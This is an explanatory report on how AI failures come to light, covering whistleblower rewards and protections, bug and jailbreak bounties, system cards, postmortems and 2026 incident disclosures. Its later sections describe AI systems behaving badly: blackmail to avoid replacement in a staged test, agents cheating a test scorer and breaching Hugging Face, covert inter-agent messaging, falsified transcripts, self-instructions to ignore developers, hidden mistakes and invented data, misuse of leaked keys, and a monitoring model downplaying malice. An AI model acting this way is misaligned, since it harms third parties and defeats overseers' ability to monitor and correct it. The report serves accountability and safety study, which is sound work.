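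In *The Incentives Matrix*, a survey experiment on more than 2,000 employees, Feldman and Lobel (2010) found that money mattered most to people who didn't find the misconduct especially offensive. For people who did, a reward added little and could even put them off. If that holds for AI, an engineer who believes a model could kill people may need less of a reward than an accountant who notices some doubtful invoices, but the engineer could still lose her income by reporting it. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, found that workers made more complaints about unsafe workplaces after their state raised unemployment benefits, so reducing the financial loss from losing a job also seems to bring people forward.

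The evidence that legal protection works is weaker. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after Enron collapsed, gave employees who report fraud at public companies new protection against dismissal. Dyck and colleagues found that employees' share of detected frauds then fell from 18% to 13%, and concluded that the protection had not encouraged employees to come forward. But the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24%, so the combined share of all other groups had to fall. Employees revealed 19% of the remaining cases before the law and 17% after it. Protection probably made little difference in those first years. Dyck and colleagues suggest that keeping a job does little good if colleagues shun the whistleblower or the company goes bankrupt.

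### The case against paying

In 2014 the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority advised Parliament against copying the American schemes, saying there was no evidence that rewards had increased the number or quality of reports. The study of appeals courts has since answered much of that objection, but the critics have others.

One objection to rewards is that they attract false reports. The SEC's two prolific tipsters show that an agency can waste a great deal of time on them. The SEC pays only after it has won a case, so a false report earns nothing. It can also permanently bar anyone who makes three frivolous claims for an award, and it barred five people in 2025. But it can't do much about people who send thousands of useless tips and never claim an award. For an AI regulator with a small staff, sorting the tips could cost more than the rewards.

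Critics also worry that employees will go straight to the government for the money instead of giving the company a chance to fix the problem. The SEC can increase an award if the whistleblower reported internally first, and whistleblowers who do so have 120 days to contact the agency without losing their place to a later informant. But the SEC cut eight awards in 2025 because whistleblowers had waited too long. Bypassing the company is a bigger concern with AI than with accounting fraud. Stopping a fraud that has lasted three years can usually wait another month, but the developer may be the only one who can switch off a faulty agent that is already running.

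Rewards might also undermine trust among colleagues. Dyck and colleagues knew of no sign of this in industries where the False Claims Act applies, but said the question needed more study. AI developers have a related, more serious worry that employees collecting evidence will copy trade secrets. A tip to the SEC is at least confidential, unlike a conversation with a reporter, and a 2016 federal law protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of law. An engineer who wants to report a danger that breaks no law can't rely on that protection.

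### Two engineers

Suppose two engineers work for the same AI company, and each will receive $1 million in shares if she stays another two years.

One engineer discovers that her company has told investors its software reads invoices automatically, when workers abroad are typing them in by hand. She tells the SEC, which eventually collects a $10 million penalty. Another engineer at the company discovers that its coding agent can escape from its test environment. She warns her managers and then the government, but the company releases the agent anyway, and no law forbids it. The company dismisses both engineers on a pretext.

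| | Company misled investors | Model is dangerous, but no law broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty collected | $10 million | $0 |
| Reward at 30% | $3 million | $0 |
| Shares lost | $1 million | $1 million |
| Result | $2 million ahead | $1 million behind |

Even the engineer who reported the invoices is taking a financial risk. If she is sure to lose her shares, she needs a better than one-in-three chance of receiving the $3 million to expect a gain, even without counting the risk that no one will hire her again. Whistleblowers also receive no award when penalties are small. In March 2024 the SEC settled its first cases of "AI washing", meaning false claims about using AI, against two investment advisers. They paid a combined $400,000, below the $1 million threshold for an award.

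The engineer who reported the agent might qualify for one of the schemes if the company had lied, for example by telling investors or a government customer that its agents could not escape. Frances Haugen took this route with her complaints to the SEC about Facebook. But the engineer's reward would then depend on what the company had promised, and she would get no reward for an equally good warning about a company that had made no such promise.

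The car industry shows that a reward scheme can cover safety. In 2021 NHTSA paid more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported that the company was slow to recall cars with faulty engines. His reward was 30% of the $81 million the agency had collected from Hyundai and Kia. The agency could collect this money because US law requires carmakers to report and recall dangerous vehicles promptly. AI developers have no general duty to recall a dangerous model.

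Paying whistleblowers a share of the fines for breaking AI laws would help only if those fines were large. With a 30% share, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would bring a reward of $300,000, less than either engineer's shares were worth. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, proposes fines of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A 30% share of the maximum fine for 30 days would be $9 million, but the draft would first have to add a reward scheme. To reward warnings about lawful dangers, Congress would have to pay from a separate fund, and someone would have to decide whether a warning about an accident that never happened had been right.

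### Who has protection now

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), who campaign for stronger whistleblower protection, write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo risked shares worth nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. Like the right-to-warn signatories, they object that most whistleblower law covers only reports of illegal conduct. New York is an exception among the states. Federal civil servants can also report a "substantial and specific" danger to the public without identifying a broken law, but most private employees can't.

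California's SB 53 has partly closed this gap since January 2026. It protects employees who report that a developer of the most advanced models has violated SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger through a "catastrophic" risk. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager who can act on them. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and update the employee each month on their response.

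The threshold is very high, since "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. An employee who had predicted the attack on Hugging Face would have been protected only if they had good reason to think that something far worse could happen. The law also protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group and weakened the law's safeguards. An engineer outside the group would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers breaches of law.

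The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and requires an employer that dismisses a whistleblower to prove it had another reason. People can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent, which SB 53 does not allow. The EU's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025 that lets people send documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously. Neither the directive nor the tool offers a reward, and the directive does not cover a danger that breaks no rule and defeats no rule's purpose.

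Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would go further than SB 53 by protecting someone who reports a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the conduct is legal. It would also stop companies from forcing retaliation claims into private arbitration. An employee who proved retaliation could get her job back and twice her lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. If the engineer who reported the agent had earned $400,000 a year and been out of work for two years, she could receive $1.6 million in doubled pay. She would receive this only if the company had retaliated, because the bill offers no reward for an accurate report.

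Retaliation is hard to prove because a company can nearly always give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive who had recently objected to a planned product. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. The same problem would arise in the dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October.

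The bill has wide support but has not become law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups backing it. In June 2026 Grassley and a Democratic senator proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In late September he tried to get his own bill through the Senate without a vote. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) still listed that bill as pending on November 5. Nearly two weeks later Congress had not settled the defence bill either, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

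The draft Great American AI Act contains its own whistleblower protections, but it would also override state laws on the development of AI models for three years. It is unclear whether that would include the whistleblower clauses in California's SB 53.

### Paying outsiders for flaws

Companies themselves also pay for reports through bug bounties, which reward outsiders who find a fault in a product and report it privately. OpenAI started one in April 2023 with payments of $200 to $20,000, and raised the maximum to $100,000 in March 2025. The programme was for security holes, such as a way to read another customer's data. It excluded false or harmful answers and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its own rules. Google's AI bounty, which began in October 2025 and pays up to $30,000, has similar exclusions. Google asks people to report bad answers through the feedback button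 in the product.

Companies have a reasonable case for these exclusions. A programmer can close a security hole, but a harmful answer may come from the model as a whole, and a company that paid for every bad answer would soon have millions of claims. But the exclusions mean the usual bounties pay nothing for most of the failures that users, reporters and bereaved families have exposed.

Separate bounties for safety flaws have had narrow targets. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to get past a new safeguard against questions about chemical weapons. It received more than 300,000 chats from 339 people and paid $55,000 to four who passed every stage, one of them using a single jailbreak throughout. Anthropic published the results. That July OpenAI offered $25,000 for one prompt that would make ChatGPT Agent answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. It chose the participants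 and made them sign a confidentiality agreement that covered their prompts, the model's answers and anything they found.

OpenAI's ordinary security reporters must also keep the details secret until the company lets them publish, which it aims to do within 90 days. The usual convention lets researchers publish once 90 days have passed. The difference matters most when a company is slow to fix a fault or would be embarrassed by it. Outsiders who accept the money often have to give up control over publication.

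A bounty can be more open than this. In 2021 Twitter published the code for the program that cropped users' pictures and offered prizes to anyone who could show that it was biased. Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student in Switzerland, won the top prize of $3,500. He generated artificial faces, altered them slightly, and showed that the program tended to favor faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Anyone could check his method. Elon Musk bought Twitter the next year and laid off most of the team that had run the contest.

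## What do developers disclose about their own systems?

A company that runs a bug bounty can delay publication of the flaws that outsiders find. It has even more control over disclosure of the faults its own staff find, because outsiders may not know they exist. Developers publish some of these faults in system cards, as test findings. They also publish postmortems, usually about failures that users have already seen. Occasionally a developer is the first to disclose a real-world failure, because no outsider had noticed it.

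### Blackmail in a staged test

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card of more than 100 pages. The card describes a test in which the model worked as an assistant at an invented company. It could read emails showing that the company would soon replace it with another model, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. Testers instructed it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. In many runs, it threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer stopped the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new model shared its values.

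Anthropic explained that it had designed the scenario to leave the model two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When the model had more choices, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers, so the 84% blackmail rate doesn't predict how often it would blackmail a real engineer. Meta had complained that year about reporters who pressured its chatbots, but Anthropic designed its own high-pressure test and published both the set-up and the rate. In June it put 16 models from several developers through a similar scenario and released the code so outsiders could repeat the test. In that test, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4 both chose blackmail in 96% of runs.

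Anthropic also reported in the system card that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic said it had largely fixed the problem before the release. Few companies publish an independent adviser's recommendation not to sell their product, even an early version of it.

But developers decide which tests to run and when to publish the results. Some have published system cards months after a release or not at all, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without one, saying it was not a frontier model. Short tests can also miss behaviour that appears only when a model pursues a goal over a long period, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. OpenAI ran into this problem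 with an internal model built to work alone for very long stretches. In a passage quoted by thezvi, the company said that limited internal use had revealed unwanted behaviour its existing tests had not captured.

A developer's warning may not prevent a failure. In July 2026 the OECD's monitor listed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted users' files and whole databases. According to the entry, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), OpenAI had warned of potential risks beforehand. Software writes these entries, so this one is a weak source, but it is plausible that few customers had read the warnings.

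Developers publish system cards when they release models, so a model with faults too serious for release may never get one. If a developer shelves a model because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, the testing has worked as it should, but the public may never learn about the fault unless someone tells a reporter.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic said their tests had missed

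On Thursday, April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users posted examples of the chatbot praising absurd business plans and congratulating someone who claimed to have stopped taking medication. On Sunday, Sam Altman wrote that recent updates had made the model "too sycophant-y and annoying". That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company published a short explanation on April 29 and a longer one on May 2.

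The longer account is unusually informative. During training, developers reward a model for answers that score well on some measure, and OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The standard tests had looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results, and later called this the wrong decision.

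OpenAI published a warning from its own testers within eight days of the release. In the hypothetical lender's case, a lawyer or a leaker would have had to find the engineer's message. But OpenAI chose the words "slightly off" for this warning. In November 2025 The New York Times reported that, before the new version's release, the staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found it too eager to flatter. If so, the company's account was accurate but incomplete, and it made the warning sound milder than it was.

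Other developers could learn from the episode. Sycophancy was among the faults Anthropic looked for that summer when it tested OpenAI's public models.

Anthropic's best-known postmortem that year concerned faults that were much harder to see. From August 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse, and some suspected the company of quietly lowering quality to save money. On September 17 Anthropic blamed three bugs in the systems that run its models and denied ever reducing quality because of demand. One bug, which began on August 5, at first sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong kind of server. After a routine change on August 29, the share reached 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in that period had at least one message misrouted. The other two bugs sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers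 or made the model skip the most likely next word.

Anthropic said its tests had missed the decline in Claude's answers partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules had also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had noticed the problem. Users were right that something had changed, but they couldn't have proved it, because each saw only a few responses that vary anyway. They also couldn't check Anthropic's denial that it had lowered quality because of demand. Still, Anthropic gave dates, percentages and technical details, and would have been embarrassed if a former employee had contradicted them.

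### Six incidents that nobody had reported

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with reports on six incidents. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Two of the incidents involved the summaries that an agent periodically writes of its work during a long task. The agent continues from the summary, so anything it writes there can affect what it does next.

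The details in the table come from Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (2026), Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* and The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

| What the models did | Dates, scale and outcome |
| --- | --- |
| An unreleased model in the Astra family wrote instructions into its own summaries, including one to ignore developers' messages | July 18, 2026; OpenAI discovered it on August 9 and found 27 such summaries |
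| In training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes telling itself to hide mistakes or invent missing data | OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored, and in 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra |
| A model searched public code on GitHub for exposed access keys while looking for earnings data | May 15, 2026; OpenAI discovered it ten days later. One key worked, but the model couldn't get the data and made up the figures |
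| Models uploaded a data file and an image to public websites without asking the user | October 2025 and January 2026; the uploads succeeded, but the steps they were meant to help with failed |
| Models in separate training runs left each other messages in an internal software store | Agents used other runs' notes to improve their own answers |
| Agents told to use only local files put a workbook on a public website so that other agents could download it | April 2026; OpenAI blamed a faulty file set-up, repaired it, and later turned off live internet access during training |

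Users could not have exposed most of this with screenshots, because the evidence was in OpenAI's logs. The invented earnings figures might have reached a reader, but the model claimed they came from the website it had been asked to use, so they would have looked like an ordinary answer.

OpenAI said that the reports do not show how common misalignment is. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company also did not present them as covering all known cases or the full range of severity. The figures for hidden mistakes are still useful. The rate fell from about one summary in 47 to one in 370 between two models, which is a real improvement if OpenAI's monitoring detected them equally well in both.

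Under OpenAI's framework, any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams decide what to do with it. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. It has set no fixed timetable for complex cases but may issue an early notice, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*.

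OpenAI discovered the search for access keys around May 25 and published it 114 days later. If the 12 days had run from the discovery, the public would have heard by about June 10, but that deadline probably would not have applied, because the key belonged to somebody else and cases involving third parties generally go on the slow track. *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the attack on Hugging Face would go on the slow track too. OpenAI has good reasons for this, since a victim may need time to fix a vulnerability before anyone describes it. But it leaves the public with no promised date for learning about the incidents most likely to have harmed someone outside the company.

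Under the framework, an employee who thinks an incident should be public but is overruled can appeal to senior leadership. The right-to-warn signatories had asked for an independent body that staff could go to, which the framework doesn't provide.

OpenAI says on its alignment blog that it also uses AI models to search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood worsened. The models then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change. This could catch failures that nobody thought to post, but it would probably miss errors that comfort the user, such as the alleged reassurance to the woman dying of colon cancer.

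### What companies tell their investors

OpenAI chose to make its six reports, and one company's choice can't show how often AI companies in general admit failures. A rough check is possible for companies registered with the SEC, which must describe in their filings the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important and can be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?*, a November 2026 preprint by Allmendinger and colleagues, tested whether these filings had warned of the kinds of harm that the companies' AI systems later caused.

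Researchers collected 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, and 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They used language models to sort the incidents, and the passages about AI in the filings, into 24 types of risk. A human who independently labelled 100 of the incidents agreed closely with the main model. To compare a company's filings across an incident, the researchers needed an annual report from before it and another regular filing from after it, which left 1,901 incidents.

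| | The company had warned of this type of risk before the incident | It had not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Next filing warned of it, or the company reported the incident in a filing | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Neither | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half the incidents involved a type of risk that the company did not mention before or after. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%.

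Two incidents from November 2024 show how the matching works. In one, Google's Gemini told Vidhay Reddy to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned investors about that type of risk, so the researchers counted the incident in the top left cell. In the other, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Alphabet's filings contained no warning about that type of harm, so the researchers counted it in the bottom right cell.

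The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false answers and security faults, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and damage to the news media. To test how much of this was chance, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. Chance alone would have produced a prior warning for 54% of the system failures and 29% of the harms to society. Companies had actually warned in advance of 62% and 1%. They were therefore only a little better than chance at warning about the system failures they went on to have, but their silence about harms to society was much too consistent to be an accident. The researchers think companies rarely disclose these harms because few people can sue over damage to society as a whole, so it seldom costs the company money.

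Warnings have become more common, and the share of incidents that companies never warned about fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But companies rarely expanded their warnings after a failure. In 746 of the 845 incidents that they warned about both before and after, they left the relevant passage as it was or revised it without adding anything about that type of risk.

The paper's abstract states that AI companies "themselves report fewer than 2% of incidents", but this figure covers only securities filings. A system card or a blog post, such as Google's explanation of its AI Overviews, would not count. The sample excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was filing with the SEC, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. The 1.7% also measures something different from the 3% of incidents that Hadan and colleagues credited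 to developers. They credited whoever first told the public, by any route, whereas a company in the filings study gets credit even for reporting an incident that was already public.

Companies can often lawfully leave an incident out of a filing, too, because one bad chatbot answer hardly matters to an investor in a company as large as Alphabet. But the matching of incidents to warnings is generous, because a general sentence about inaccurate AI counts as a warning. Even if a warning about any kind of AI harm had counted, 26% of the incidents would still have had no warning.

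### Reasons to own up, and reasons not to

Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was reporting incidents voluntarily because it was important to share what it was learning. Other developers can use this information. If one company's agents put files on public websites when they can't reach each other's folders, other companies' agents may do the same.

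Fear of discovery probably explains the timing better. In early September Reuters reported that OpenAI had known about its agents' activity on the German wiki and decided not to disclose it. OpenAI confirmed the incident, promised a disclosure framework within weeks (The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*), and wrote that it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such incidents (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*). On September 9 a letter published by Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cited an OpenAI staffer who had told Time magazine about related incidents inside the company. The six reports came out a week later. By then OpenAI could expect more incidents to surface, and customers who trust an agent with their files would be angrier to learn about one from a reporter than from OpenAI.

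The reasons to keep quiet are mostly financial and legal. In California's case against OpenAI, every report that gives the date the company discovered a problem helps to show what it knew. Disclosure can also make an honest company look worse than its rivals. If two developers' agents each misbehave ten times in a year and only one developer publishes its cases, a customer who counts published incidents will buy from the other. A developer that discloses therefore has good reason to want rules for everyone. OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements a week before it published the six reports (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, also wants the law to require these disclosures. He told Fortune (2026) that American transparency laws did not cover the recent incidents and that "voluntary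 disclosure has its limits".

Management or the board revealed 30% of the large corporate frauds in Dyck and colleagues' study. Listed companies have to publish audited accounts and correct any errors in them, and a new chief executive may be glad to expose a predecessor's fraud. AI developers have no equivalent of an annual audit to force a decision about each failure.

American prosecutors also reward companies that report their own crimes. Under a policy that the Justice Department's Criminal Division revised in May 2025, a company that reports its own crime, cooperates fully and fixes the problem will avoid prosecution if there are no aggravating circumstances, though it must give up its profits from the crime. A company that cooperates without having reported itself can still face charges, and its fine can be cut by at most half. In August 2025 the department declined to prosecute the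 insurer Liberty Mutual, which had reported bribes paid by its Indian subsidiary. The company gave up about $4.7 million.

Prosecutors count a report as voluntary only if the company makes it reasonably promptly and before there is an imminent threat that the matter will come out anyway. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update would not qualify, because users had already complained. The report on the access keys might meet the second condition, since nobody outside the company seems to have known about the incident, but after 114 days it probably would not count as prompt. An AI developer that met both conditions would get no comparable reward, because most of these failures are not crimes and prosecutors have nothing to offer.

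## Who revealed the AI agent incidents of 2026?

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each learned that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned that agents it was testing had tried to deceive people on the open internet. All these agents were being tested rather than used by customers, so users and reporters could not see what they did.

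Customers might never have encountered this behaviour. In OpenAI's later tests, its models' tendency to attack the systems around them could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. All three organisations had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do, so some of the most dangerous versions of a model run where the fewest people can see them.

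The table lists the main cases in the order they became public. The operator is whoever was running the agent, which was the developer in every case except AISI's. Delays are counted from the first day of the event, and a dash means that a detail has not been established.

| Case | Happened | Operator knew | Public knew | Days from event to public | Days from operator knowing to public | First discloser |
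| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 16 (the attack); July 21 (OpenAI's part) | 5; 10 | 1 | Hugging Face, the victim |
| OpenAI: unreleased model posts to GitHub | – | – | July 20 | – | – | OpenAI |
| Anthropic: three organisations breached | From April | July 24 | July 30 | 91–120 | 6 | Anthropic |
| AISI: 19 unsanctioned actions | July 25–28 | July 28 | August 4 | 10 | 7 | AISI |
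| OpenAI: German-language wiki | – | Weeks or months earlier | September 4 | – | Weeks or months | Reuters |
| Google: a test | May | – | September | 93–152 | – | The Wall Street Journal |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | By August 12 | About September 23 | About 97 | About 42 | – |
| OpenAI: US government websites | – | – | About September 25 | – | – | – |

Most of the dates in the first four rows come from the organisations involved. Cyber Daily gives the date of AISI's post. Koch cites Reuters for the wiki incident, and New York Times reports of September 23 and 25 for the Medicare portal and the government websites. The Times may not have been the first to report either. Koch says OpenAI kept the wiki incident quiet for weeks, while Nolan reported that it did so for months. Google confirmed its case after the Journal reported it.

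Of the six incidents whose first discloser is known, the operator revealed three, a newspaper or news agency revealed two, and a victim revealed one. None first came to light through a customer, lawsuit or regulator.

### Two companies investigating one attack

On July 16 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced that it had detected an intrusion earlier that week. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had run the attack from start to finish and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions and had used an AI model to reconstruct them within hours. It had also told law enforcement. But it didn't know which model the agents ran on, and it wrote as though somebody had sent them on purpose.

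The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. OpenAI didn't yet know that the intruder was its own agents.

On July 19 a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about unusual activity on the company's network. Staff traced it to agents that were taking ExploitGym, a difficult cybersecurity test. They found credentials for Hugging Face among the agents' files, and on July 20 they asked the company to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the attack, and that the name of one of OpenAI's servers had turned up in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this exchange his favourite detail because it was how OpenAI found out that it was responsible. OpenAI publicly acknowledged its responsibility on July 21.

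Hugging Face could prove that the attack had happened but could not identify the attacker. The attacker's records were at OpenAI, which did not know there was a victim.

Koch complains, correctly, that OpenAI disclosed the incident only after Hugging Face had announced it, but OpenAI says it published one day after making the connection. The question it asked Hugging Face as a customer supports this account, since a company that already knew would have had little reason to draw attention to itself. Even without the notice of July 16, OpenAI would probably have traced the credentials to Hugging Face, so Hugging Face would have learned who was responsible. I doubt that the public would have learned as quickly, because OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach for about four weeks before it told even the agency concerned.

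### The warnings before July 20

The "Operator knew" date of July 20 is also generous to OpenAI. That is when the company connected its agents to Hugging Face, but some of its staff had seen the agents misbehave much earlier.

In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorised message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately left notes for one another. The team also saw agents accessing the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On June 27 a security tool raised an alert. Responders connected it to ExploitGym and the message board, and the on-call staff decided that the test did not have to stop, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported. On July 5 a second alert led responders to discover that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal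 system. The responders took the system offline, and cybersecurity tests resumed two days later. By July 8 agents were accessing the internet again.

OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, although responders to the June 27 alert had identified it eight days earlier. The company acknowledged that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. About eight weeks passed between the internal team's first observation and the public statement, and the attack on Hugging Face happened in the last two weeks of that period.

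An employee who wanted to warn the public in June would have had very little to disclose, because the agents had broken rules inside OpenAI but, as far as anyone there seems to have known, had harmed nobody outside the company. That rule-breaking took on a different meaning after the Hugging Face attack.

### What five weeks of reports added

OpenAI's first account was short and partly misleading. OpenAI (2026) wrote on July 21 that its models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had broken into Hugging Face to get the answers. A week later it added that the agents had used other people's credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face then published a technical account with lines of code and evidence from its own systems. On August 5 OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that agents had been passing messages since May.

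On August 26 OpenAI published a 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published 91 pages on the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026) compared the two in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

OpenAI's report supplied most of what is known about the earlier alerts, the staff's responses to them and the other organisations affected. Those organisations included a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and a user of a service identified only as "Organization 1".

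METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had discovered a way to cheat on any of the test's problems within four hours. Most did not need Hugging Face for the answers. They had read that the automatic scorer might reject an answer obtained by cheating, and the most common reason they gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

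OpenAI agreed in its August 26 post and added that the version of the scorer it was using did not check how agents had found the answer. The agents had gained nothing by attacking another company. OpenAI also found that 198 of the test's 898 problems had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93% of the problems agents discussed on the board.

This changed the explanation in a way that matters for prevention. If the agents had wanted only the answers, OpenAI could have focused on keeping the answers out of reach. Agents that keep attacking after they have the answers are harder to guard against, because almost any system might hold something useful to them. The public learned this because two outside groups read the agents' reasoning.

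The investigators also found that agents had tried to falsify the records of their own actions. More than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, contained false outputs that agents had planted, though the ones the investigators saw were obvious trials. They found no successful changes to the original transcripts for the week they studied, and the agents seldom seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the scorer. These findings are reassuring about this incident but less so about internal use in general, because the investigation relied mainly on the transcripts. A future agent that could alter them unnoticed might leave investigators with no record of what it did.

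### What stayed closed

OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to reviewing the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, almost entirely between July 7 and July 13. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the company's own investigation, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. The public depends on OpenAI for information about three things outside that week: the June 27 decision to let the test continue, the response to the July 5 alert, and the period up to July 19, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters.

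The investigators also couldn't query the model that did most of the damage. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The rest came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never planned to release and had since shut down and made inaccessible, even to its own researchers. An auditor who tried to reproduce the attack with GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore not be testing the model behind most of it.

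In its statement at the top of the report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR says that three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Neither group took payment from OpenAI.

*Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* drew a long discussion on the forum LessWrong, where readers were grateful for the report but harshly criticized its terms. One called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow. Another said nobody should call a report independent if the company under investigation could redact it. A third pointed out in reply that OpenAI had first planned for two days on site and had let the team return twice when its data proved insufficient.

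According to the same discussion, the team had so little time that it relied heavily on OpenAI's models to read the transcripts, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. In one case the model's summary made an agent's plainly malicious act sound harmless. The investigators found no sign that the model had done this deliberately. They caught this error but may have missed others.

I think the objection to the scope is the strongest of these. METR and Redwood explained well what the agents did, but people made the decisions that let the agents continue. Minnesota's lawyers looked for decisions of that kind in the tobacco companies' files, and California's lawsuit may have to establish them in the same way. OpenAI said in August that it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

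Its report also omits the instructions its researchers gave the agents. Forlini asked about this and got no reply. Without those instructions, outsiders can't judge how far the agents went beyond what the researchers asked for.

### Not knowing, and not telling

The delays in the table consist of the time an operator took to notice the incident and the time it then knew but said nothing. Almost all of Anthropic's delay came before it noticed.

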